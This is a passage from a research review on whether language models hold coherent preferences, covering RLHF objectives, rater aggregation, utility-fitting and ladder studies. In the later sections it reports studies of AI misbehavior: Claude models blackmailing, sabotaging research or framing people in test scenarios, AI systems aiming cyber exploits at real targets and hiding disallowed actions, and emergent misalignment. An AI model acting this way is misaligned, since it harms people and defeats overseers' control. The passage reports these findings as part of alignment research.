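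The character is also easy to disturb. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to the default Assistant, and reports that some ordinary conversations push a model away from it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) finds that assistants pick up traits from stories about human characters who resemble them, even though the stories give no direct evidence about the Assistant. Deliberate training can make the character more uniform across models. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained different models toward the same written character, and their preferences among traits became much more alike, with an average rank correlation of 0.87.

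Some preferences seem to affect text outside the Assistant's own turns. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a dice problem, which the model prefers, and a plan to poison a city's water. The model wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Similar prompts gave the same pattern, while the pretrained version typically wrote each result about equally often. The preference is stable, but it doesn't belong only to the Assistant character.

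In the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users interact with "quasi-agents," each tied to the memory of one conversation. The views would then belong to the quasi-agents, so two conversations that disagree would involve two of them, and neither would have contradicted itself. Even if he is right, the café owner and the organizer still got conflicting answers from the same product.

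## Why rewarding one answer at a time does not secure consistency

Standard preference training does not penalize a model for giving a café owner and a union organizer conflicting estimates of job losses. Pres and colleagues trace this and many other failures to the assumption, behind most language-model training, that developers can specify and judge a model's behavior one prompt at a time. The argument that this assumption leaves consistency to chance has several steps, some stronger than others.

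### No term links two prompts

RLHF maximizes an average over the prompts in a dataset D:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Everything inside the large brackets concerns one prompt x. If a model's behavior on each prompt could vary independently, the best overall policy would combine the best policies for each prompt. The exact solution for a prompt therefore depends only on that prompt's rewards and base probabilities.

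Suppose the café owner's question and the organizer's are equally common. Each has two possible answers, "many jobs lost" and "few jobs lost," and the base model gives each half the time. Raters favor "many" in the owner's conversation and "few" in the organizer's, so the favored answer has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. At β = 0.5, three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Average reward | KL penalty × β | Total | How often the two answers agree |
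|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution: 88% "many" to the owner, 88% "few" to the organizer | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 21% |
| Base model: an even split for both | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Always "many" to both | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 100% |

The only policy that never contradicts itself comes last, and always answering "few" to both would score the same.

Supervised fine-tuning also sums a loss over separate examples, and training with verifiable rewards sums rewards over separate prompts. Verifiable rewards carry less risk of contradiction. If each reward marks the correct answer, a model that earns full reward on every prompt can't contradict itself, because correct answers are consistent with each other. Human judgments can conflict, so rewards based on them don't guarantee consistency.

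### What comparisons leave open

Raters nearly always compare two answers to the same prompt, so their choices determine the rewards only up to an added constant c(x) for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that this constant doesn't affect the best policy. Adding it scales every answer's multiplier by the same factor, e^(c(x)/β), and dividing by Z(x) cancels that factor.

If a reward model gives a score of 3 to an answer about taxes and 1 to an answer about wages, we can't conclude that the tax answer is better, because adding 5 to every score for the wage prompt would fit the comparisons it was trained on equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device."

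The unknown constant is a sign that no comparison connects one prompt with another, but it doesn't cause contradictions, since it has no effect on the trained policy. Raters could connect prompts by comparing an answer to one with an answer to another. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for such comparisons and find no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that comparisons across prompts make sense only if answers to all prompts share a single reward scale.

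Even a perfect common scale would not measure whether two answers fit together. Let x₁ be the owner's question and x₂ the organizer's, and write M for "many" and F for "few." Whatever the rewards are,

$$\begin{aligned}&\big[r(x_1,M)+r(x_2,M)\big]+\big[r(x_1,F)+r(x_2,F)\big]\\&\quad=\big[r(x_1,M)+r(x_2,F)\big]+\big[r(x_1,F)+r(x_2,M)\big]\end{aligned}$$

The first line adds up the rewards for the two consistent pairs of answers, and the second adds up the rewards for the two contradictory pairs. Because the totals are equal, the consistent pairs can't both score higher than both contradictory pairs. Developers can reward "many" everywhere or "few" everywhere, but no set of single-answer rewards can express "either answer, as long as both users get the same one." A consistency function φ can express this because it scores the two answers together.

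### What a rater can notice

The rater who reads the café owner's conversation sees a reasonable answer, and so does the rater who reads the organizer's. Neither has any evidence that the two answers conflict. An AI judge that also reads one conversation at a time would have the same problem.

Raters can notice a contradiction within a conversation, so preference training may reduce such contradictions, as it seemed to in the story experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues.

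Written guidelines can partly make up for what raters don't see. If the guidelines state what the evidence on job losses shows, two raters who never read each other's conversations can still apply the same standard. But guidelines help only with the claims their writers thought to include.

### Consistent raters can teach inconsistent views

A further difficulty would remain even if every rater judged every question and never contradicted themselves. Philosophers call it the **discursive dilemma**, and Christian List and Philip Pettit analyzed it in 2002. Suppose three raters consider the following claims:

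- **P:** Raising the minimum wage would reduce poverty.
- **If P then Q:** If raising it would reduce poverty, the government should raise it.
- **Q:** The government should raise the minimum wage.

| | P | If P then Q | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | True | True | True |
| Rater 2 | True | False | False |
| Rater 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Each rater's view makes sense. Rater 2 thinks a raise would reduce poverty but eliminate too many jobs, and rater 3 thinks it wouldn't reduce poverty at all. Yet most raters accept P, most accept that P implies Q, and most reject Q.

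Now suppose a chatbot faces each claim in a separate prompt, and the raters choose between an answer that accepts the claim and one that rejects it. Each prompt has a two-to-one majority, so the reward model fits a gap of ln 2 in favor of the majority's answer. If the base model accepts and rejects each claim equally often, the exact solution gives these results:

| | Gives the majority's answer to each prompt | Contradicts itself across the three prompts |
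|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 67% | 48% |
| β = 0.5 | 80% | 58% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

At β = 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split on every question and contradicts itself about half the time, although no rater contradicts themselves. Stronger optimization makes the contradiction almost certain.

Each prompt in this case has only two answers and a clear winner, so the problem differs from a preference cycle, which involves three or more answers to one prompt. Borda count, the Copeland rule and Nash learning would all pick the same winner, so changing the voting rule for individual prompts doesn't help.

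Suppose a rule for deciding connected claims of this kind treats all raters equally and decides every claim in the same way, using only the votes on that claim. List and Pettit proved that such a rule can't always turn consistent individual judgments into a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

The ways around this result all involve handling several claims at once. Developers could take votes on P and the conditional and then deduce Q, even though two of the three raters reject Q. They could also keep each rater's judgments together and train the model on one person's complete view. The usual practice of pooling anonymous labels rules out this second method because it discards the record of which rater gave which label.

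Large enough majorities prevent the dilemma. If more than two-thirds of raters favor each of three answers, fewer than a third oppose each one, so at least one rater must favor all three. If that rater is consistent, the three answers don't conflict. The majorities in the example are exactly two-thirds, which is just too small to guarantee this. With ten connected claims, the majorities would have to exceed 90%.

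This protection also assumes that the same people judge every claim. In practice, different raters see different prompts, so two raters with opposite views can teach the model to contradict itself in just two answers. It is unclear how often either problem occurs in real preference data.

### Generalization decides most cases

Users ask far more questions than raters see. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, which used the Bradley-Terry model to rank 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per chatbot. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in just one comparison, so N answers yield only N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each answer takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

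Reward models can still work because they predict scores from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer, rather than learning each score separately. Sun and colleagues prove that these predictions become accurate with enough data if the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding.

The guarantee improves slowly with more comparisons when embeddings have many dimensions. With ten dimensions and a smoothness value of 2, halving the bound on the error takes roughly 64 times as many comparisons, and real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *Reviving The Classics* suggests that prompts may occupy a much simpler region of this space, which would make learning easier. But it also allows that rewards may change so abruptly between prompts that what is learned from one doesn't apply to another.

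A smooth reward helps most with rewordings, because prompts that mean the same thing tend to have similar embeddings. It helps less when a small change in the question calls for a different answer. The reward models that Shen, Chen and colleagues tested did little better than chance on such questions. A smooth reward also doesn't guarantee consistency between a café budget and an answer about labor economics, even though both depend on the same estimate of job losses.

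The same preference comparisons often support several lessons equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, a model may learn when to refuse or how to format its answers but little about subtle truthfulness.

The same training examples can be consistent with more than one set of values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents described.

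### Shared weights

The main objection to this argument is that all prompts share one set of weights, so an update that changes the answer to one question also changes the answers to others. Learning one outlook that explains thousands of ratings may be easier than learning thousands of unrelated habits. If so, a model could become consistent even though its training never rewards consistency.

Sharing weights doesn't force a model to answer everyone alike, though the objection is right that real training doesn't reach the ideal of solving each prompt separately. In the first example, a policy that treats the owner and the organizer identically can score at most 0.50, while one that distinguishes between them can score 0.72. A large model can easily tell the two apart from what they write, so training pushes it toward answering them differently.

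Shared weights therefore matter most where the ratings don't favor different answers for different users. Experiments on how training carries over to new situations provide evidence about whether shared weights then produce a single outlook.

### When training spreads widely

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to write insecure code also expressed malicious views on unrelated subjects, which they called **emergent misalignment**. The training examples didn't require such views, so the finding supports the idea that a broad trait can be easier to learn than an isolated habit.

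The trait appears in only some answers, though. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained in ways known to produce emergent misalignment, and found that between 9% and 17% of their answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. A model whose answers are misaligned one time in eight and ordinary otherwise has acquired a widespread trait, but it hasn't become consistent.

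Wu and colleagues' main experiment tests more directly whether training can teach an outlook. They wrote short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of someone with a particular belief about themselves. The six beliefs were being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. They trained ten open models, of 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time.

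They then gave the models a questionnaire with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one for each belief. The training had covered only immediate reactions, but the questionnaire also covered rules for living, ways of coping, what the model would notice or remember, and how it would explain events. On these untrained subjects, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. This shift was 0.7 to 1.4 times as large as the shift on immediate reactions.

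The models learned more than a general negative or positive tone. The trained belief made up 46% to 52% of the choices with its tone, compared with the third expected if training had taught only tone. The training also changed what models did on other tasks. When asked factual questions they could answer, models trained to react as if they were incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite belief.

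This is good evidence that a model can learn an outlook from examples that never state it. But the outlook was far from uniform. Training raised the trained belief's share of choices to between 31% and 41%, compared with 16.7% expected by chance, so most choices still expressed one of the other five beliefs.

The spread was also weaker when the reactions came from two beliefs instead of one. RLHF preference datasets combine the views of many raters, so if ratings work the same way, pooled judgments should teach a weaker shared outlook than examples written from one viewpoint. This is a conjecture, because Wu and colleagues trained on example replies instead of comparisons.

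### When training stays narrow

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, show how much depends on the content of the training data. They tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional scenarios where the model, acting as an agent, could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples:

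| Additional training | Misbehavior in the test scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test in which the model behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Near-copies in which it also reasons about its values (30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Training on near-copies of the test eventually improved the model's behavior on the test but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Training on ethical advice did as well on the test with 28 times less data, and it also improved the audit results, even though the advice examples were ordinary chats in which the user faced the dilemma, while in the test the model had to act.

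The researchers conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than demonstrating the behavior alone. This would help explain the difference in carry-over, because a reason applies to more situations than a single decision does. A comparison of two answers usually records which one was preferred but not why, so ordinary preference data may be poorly suited to teaching principles.

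Reward models can also fail to generalize. Kutasov and colleagues used the reward model from Claude's RLHF to choose which near-copies to train on. This worked even worse than choosing the examples in which another model judged that Claude had behaved well. They think the reward model was poor at identifying good behavior in such scenarios.

The researchers suspect that when alignment training leaves a gap, a model falls back on habits from pretraining, including what it absorbed from science fiction about how AIs behave. Two of their results fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though neither targeted blackmail.

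Even that training didn't produce a single set of views. Models answered "What does Claude think?" differently from "What do you think?" The difference remained when the training included high-quality answers about Claude's values, and it also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5.

Developers can find training methods that carry over better to new settings if they search for them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours. These results show that a remedy for deception can reduce deception in new settings. But each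 agent worked on one problem at a time, so the results don't show that separate remedies together produce a consistent character.

Trained models still fail in serious ways. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. It also says that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment. This suggests developers can't yet reliably predict how far the effects of a given kind of training will carry over to new situations.

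### When single-answer training could succeed

Pres and colleagues accept that training on separate answers may produce global consistency. They say this mainly requires regularities in the process that generates the data, a model flexible enough to capture them, and data that cover enough cases. Large models are probably flexible enough, although the same flexibility lets them learn to treat users differently.

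Pres and colleagues emphasize the coverage condition. They argue that developers have nearly exhausted the data they can easily obtain, yet sycophancy and factual contradictions persist. Data scarcity is a weaker objection than it seems, because Kutasov and colleagues got better results from 3 million tokens of well-chosen data than from 85 million tokens of obvious data.

Whether the data have the necessary regularities depends on the subject. Correct answers about capitals and dates all describe the same world, so a model that becomes more accurate on each question tends to become more consistent. But ratings on contested questions come from people who disagree, so a model could learn the majority's answer to every question and end up with a combination of views that no consistent person could hold.

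The problem is even worse when raters favor different answers for different users, because the more accurately a model learns their ratings, the less consistent it becomes. Single-answer training should therefore make a model most consistent on settled facts and least consistent on questions where the favored answer depends on who is asking.

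## Do models have coherent preferences?

A model that learns from one rating at a time could end up preferring a horse to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle and a bicycle to a horse. Researchers look for such conflicts by having models choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes. They disagree about how coherent the choices are, partly because they use different standards.

### Rankings and utility functions

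Preferences are **complete** if, for any two outcomes x and y, the model prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent. They are **transitive** if a model that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z, and likewise for indifference. If a model's preferences over a list of outcomes have both properties, a **utility function** U can represent them by giving each outcome a number:

$$U(x)>U(y)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad x\succ y$$

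Only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 represent the same preferences as 1, 2 and 300.

These conditions are easier to meet than they sound. A model that always picks whichever description comes first in the alphabet would meet them, because its preferences are complete and never form a cycle. A utility function would represent those preferences perfectly. But the model would prefer "An asteroid hits Earth" to "You receive a kayak." Changing "a kayak" to "a better kayak" would raise that option's rank, while "a superb kayak" would lower it.

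Ajayi and colleagues note that philosophers often consider it easy to represent choices with a utility function. Coherent preferences should also respond sensibly when an option gets better or worse. Correctly predicting choices about new outcomes is therefore stronger evidence of coherence than fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices.

### Fitting utilities to 23 models

The best-known evidence for coherence comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), which tested 18 open and 5 proprietary chat models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers usually repeated each prompt ten times, presented every pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

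The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They favored pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few earlier comparisons.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². To predict a choice between x and y, the formula divides the gap between their means by the combined spread of the two curves:

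$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The chance of choosing x is then Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0, the model picks x 84% of the time when each variance is 0.5 and 69% of the time when each variance is 2. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this formula allows a model's preferences to be noisier for some outcomes than for others.

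Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, chose more decisively, which the researchers treat as a sign of completeness. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. The utilities fitted to more capable models also predicted more of the held-out choices. The researchers conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

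The utility function has 1,000 parameters and must account for choices among far more pairs, so it could not have predicted held-out choices if the models had chosen at random. However, the held-out pairs used the same 500 outcomes, so the alphabetical model would also have passed this test.

A test with lotteries is harder to pass by accident. It checks whether a model's utility for an even chance of $100 or nothing is close to the average of its utilities for the two outcomes. The gap shrank as models became more capable, so the utilities carried some information beyond a ranking.

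The cycle rate is harder to interpret because it also depends on how decisively a model chooses. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three outcomes and picks the higher-ranked one of any two 60% of the time. Its sampled choices will form a cycle 24% of the time. If it picks the higher-ranked one 99% of the time, the cycle rate falls to 1%, though the ranking is the same. Larger models may therefore produce fewer cycles partly because they choose more decisively.

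### What averaging over answer order hides

If a model always picks option A, regardless of which outcome is listed there, each outcome wins half its comparisons once researchers pool both orders. The Thurstonian fit then treats the model as indifferent between the outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model picks the same label in both orders, it is usually close to indifferent between the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it picked whichever was labelled A. It picked the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Always picking A therefore seems to be how GPT-4o handles a near tie. Pooling both orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models.

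The example is convincing for near ties, but order can affect other choices too. Suppose a model would pick x over y 73% of the time if order didn't matter, but whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 2 in log-odds. It then picks x 95% of the time when x comes first and 27% when x comes second. The average, 61%, looks like a mild and stable preference, but a user who asks once sees only one order, and that order may decide the answer.

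Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, measured how much the order of two options biased the choices of 20 models. Each model chose between two questions or two work tasks, then answered or started the one it had chosen. On work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favored the first option by odds of 257 to 1. The average size of the bias on those tasks was equivalent to odds of about 11 to 1 for models that answered without reasoning and about 1.8 to 1 for models that could reason first.

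Other ways of processing answers can make a model look indifferent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a similar utility experiment in which an answer that the software can't interpret counts as half a vote for each option. A model that refused to choose would then look the same as one that found the two options equally good.

### When models can decline to choose

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates from their estimated utilities, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. It chose the midpoint every time, but when they removed that option, it again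 ranked some countries above others.

Forced choices can therefore make preferences look more complete than they are. But the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally, because it may have learned to answer that way whenever someone asks about the value of human lives. Both formats measure real behavior without clearly revealing a deeper preference.

The exchange rate can also make a weak preference look extreme. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of saving N people from a country is a·ln N + b. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is

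$$\frac{N_1}{N_2}=\exp\!\left(\frac{b_2-b_1}{a}\right)$$

If a is 0.2 and the second country's b is higher by 0.46, the exchange rate is ten to one. But if every utility has a variance of 1, the model favors the second country only 63% of the time when equal numbers of lives are at stake. The ratio is large mainly because the model responds weakly to the number of people saved.

Khan and colleagues found similar instability when they gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Asking models to explain their reasoning before comparing job applicants' cover letters also changed some of their preferences considerably.

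By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar across seven languages and after changes to wording, spelling and option labels. The two results are compatible because Mazeika's team always required a choice between two outcomes, while Khan's team also changed what kinds of answers the models could give. Mazeika's outcomes also ranged from a kayak to an asteroid impact, so many of them differed greatly in value, and small changes in wording are unlikely to reverse preferences between such outcomes.

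### A test with better and worse versions

To test whether preferences extend to new outcomes, Ajayi and colleagues built "ladders" from outcomes on Mazeika's list. Each ladder has seven versions of one outcome, ordered from worst to best, with the original in the middle. One might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions, and the researchers kept 100 ladders after an audit.

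Each model compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 statements. It made each comparison 20 times, ten in each order. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often each of a ladder's seven steps beat one of the statements. If a model prefers better outcomes, its curves should never fall as the steps improve.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. The table shows this share for six models, along with the share of curves that had a statistically significant upward trend:

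| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off → on | Curves with a significant upward trend, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

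Ajayi and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models are significantly incoherent, and that reasoning helps more than model size. But the large gains from reasoning all come from the GPT-5.4 family. Reasoning made little difference to Opus and Nemotron on the main measure and made GLM worse.

### How much does one dip matter?

The main measure is strict because a curve fails if it has even one small dip. If dips were independent, a 60% pass rate would mean that about 8% of the moves between consecutive steps were dips.

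The researchers' less strict measures give much better results. The closest curve that only rises or only falls explains 93% of the variation on average, and 77% of curves have a significant upward trend. For each ladder, the researchers also fitted a simple formula to 80% of the step-and-statement pairs and used it to predict choices on the rest. On average, the formula had a 91.8% chance of giving a higher probability to a randomly chosen trial in which the ladder outcome won than to one in which it lost, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the steps. Models clearly respond to improvements in an outcome, though not at every step.

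A small dip also doesn't necessarily create a cycle. If step 4 beats a comparison statement 65% of the time and step 5 beats it 60% of the time, the model still usually prefers both steps to the statement. The dip violates only a stricter rule, **strong stochastic transitivity**. Under this rule, if x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x should beat z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z.

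People's pooled choices often break this rule too. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) analyzes an experiment in which 31 people chose between pairs of 17 snacks, and finds violations in 41.8% of triples. According to the rule, KitKat should have beaten Fruit Snacks more than 83.9% of the time, but it won only 61.3%. These results show how demanding the rule is, but they aren't a fair benchmark for a single model, because pooling people with different tastes can cause such violations.

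Even a model that follows Mazeika's formula exactly can fail the ladder test. Suppose step 4 has a mean utility of 1 and no variance, step 5 has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 3, and the comparison statement has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model prefers step 4 to the statement 84% of the time and step 5 to the statement only 73% of the time, although it prefers step 5 to step 4 more often than not. The two research teams can therefore reach different verdicts on the same choices. But Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0% or 100%, so many of the dips they found may be much larger than this one.

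### Flat curves and doubtful ladders

A flat curve passes the main test even if the model never responds to the improvements. If a comparison statement is far better than anything on the ladder, all seven steps will lose every time, which is reasonable but is little evidence of coherence. A model that always picked option A would also get a perfect score, because every step would win exactly half its comparisons.

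Flat curves seem to affect the ranking of models. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant trend in all six models, so some of the apparent gain from reasoning may come from flatter curves. A fairer score would count only curves that change.

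The ladders may also be faulty. GPT-5.5 judged whether each step improved only the intended property. Of the 146 original ladders, 9 clearly passed this check, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ladders if they passed the other two checks, which tested whether GPT-5.5 agreed with the order of the steps. Most of the final ladders therefore lack clear evidence that each step changes only the intended property.

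The tested models agreed with the intended order, which is the best reply to this objection. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 picked the better of two steps 99.0% of the time when it compared them directly. Even if all its errors involved neighboring steps, it would have misjudged only 3.5% of those pairs. Yet if dips are independent, its 41.3% pass rate implies dips at about 14% of steps. Confusion about the order can't explain so many dips, so at least some of the inconsistency comes from the model.

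The results by topic are less reliable because only one ladder concerned religion, three personal freedom, and four life and species. Pass rates were much lower on religion and personal freedom than on life and species, and the researchers suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) also varied the stakes, using a game in which scoring the most points carried a penalty such as being shut down. Eight models each faced six kinds of trade-off. The model's choices changed significantly with the severity of the scenario in 23 of the 48 combinations, and the estimated switching point fell within the tested range in only 15 of those. As with a flat curve, a lack of response doesn't prove incoherence, because a model may consistently give much more weight to one side of the trade-off.

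### Does coherence grow with scale?

In Ajayi's results, coherence does not rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed on 60.0% of curves, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The researchers note that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. They speculate that this training may increase coherence.

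Wang and colleagues support the original claim, using a broad index of capability instead of size. More capable models had stronger preferences and produced fewer cycles when choosing which questions to answer (r = −0.67 between capability and cycles).

Part of this trend comes from weaker models' bias toward the option in one position. Excluding models with a strong bias weakened the correlation to −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for work tasks. The work-task correlation was no longer statistically significant, though only 13 models were left. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for judging a model's behavior, but the filtered results are more useful for learning whether its underlying values are better ordered.

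Training can also change a model's coherence without changing its size. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured how decisively models chose among 500 items, on a scale from 0 (random choices) to 100 (the same choice every time). Further training Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents meant to give it unusual behaviors cut its score from 65.3 to 33.4, while its average on capability tests fell only from 80.7 to 75.1.

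The claim that coherence grows with scale therefore holds best when weak models are compared with strong ones on simple choices. Among capable models, size poorly predicts how well they handle better and worse versions of an outcome.

### What does preference training contribute?

These studies provide little evidence about whether preference training makes models more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no base models for comparison. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to test the same model immediately before and after preference training, but such comparisons are scarce.

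Ajayi and colleagues did something rare by including a model that had only been pretrained. GLM-4.5 Base passed on 10.1% of curves, while the finished GLM-4.5 Hybrid passed on 79.5% without reasoning. But they scored the base model from the probabilities it assigned to each answer and the finished model from the answers it gave. Exact probabilities rarely tie, so the base model may have had more small dips and fewer flat curves.

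The researchers attribute the base model's low pass rate to a strong trend in the wrong direction, yet they also report that 87.4% of its curves had a significant upward trend. These claims can't both be true if they ran the test as described. The steps also helped predict the base model's choices on 99% of ladders, which suggests that it responded to them before any later training.

Base models may also fail because they don't understand the task. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tried to compare base models with instruction-tuned versions as judges of text, but found that the base models couldn't do the judging task at all. The difference between the two therefore reflected both learning to judge and any change in what the model valued. The same problem could affect a base model that has to answer "A" or "B."

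Nutter and colleagues provide indirect evidence that later training affects decisiveness. They gave a version of Qwen3-14B's base model some extra pretraining and 200,000 examples of instruction and skills training, and it scored 18 for decisiveness. The developer's finished model, built from the same base, scored 65.3. But the researchers' version was also far less capable, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training from the rest of the developer's process.

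They also tested two finished versions of Olmo 3 32B that started from the same model. The instruction-following version scored 61.3 and the reasoning version scored 33.2. The gap may mean that different training produces different degrees of decisiveness, but the researchers suspect that the reasoning version's chat format distorted some of their other measurements.

In theory, preference training could also reduce cycles without changing a model's ranking. Suppose a base model picks the higher-ranked of any two outcomes 60% of the time, and training raises this to 92%. The share of three-outcome sets in which its sampled choices form a cycle would fall from 24% to 7%. Researchers would therefore need to check both whether the ranking had improved and how consistently the model followed it to show that preference training had made the model's values more coherent.

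## Do a model's answers, beliefs and actions agree?

A model that ranks outcomes coherently when it chooses between A and B may still express different priorities in an essay, in another language or while it carries out a task. Many tests of this compare two sets of measurements and report their correlation, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if neither helps to predict the other. The correlation can be low even when the model is consistent, because the two questions may measure different things or one of the measurements may be mostly noise.

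### Short answers, long answers and prices

Early studies disagreed about how much a model's answers depend on the way a question is asked. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that some models changed their answers when the wording changed or when they could reply freely instead of picking an option. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including translations. It found that models with at least 34 billion parameters were relatively consistent across rewordings, question formats and related questions on one topic. They were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Some of that variation is reasonable, since a model can call euthanasia morally wrong and still think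 it should be legal.

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared how models rank values in short and long answers. In the short answers, models chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Each action expressed certain values, such as honesty or privacy, so the choices yielded a ranking of 301 values. In the long answers, models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with the values they preferred most. Values that tended to appear earlier ranked higher.

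The rankings of values from short and long answers correlated only weakly in five families of small models. Rankings from five-argument answers matched those from longer answers less well than rankings from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other. The method may explain some of this, because a writer may open with the easiest argument instead of the most important one. One family, OLMo, ranked values inconsistently even when it answered the same prompts again, so its short and long answers were unlikely to agree. Extra considerations in a long answer are harmless if it supports the same action as the short one, and comparing rankings of values doesn't show how often the recommended action changed.

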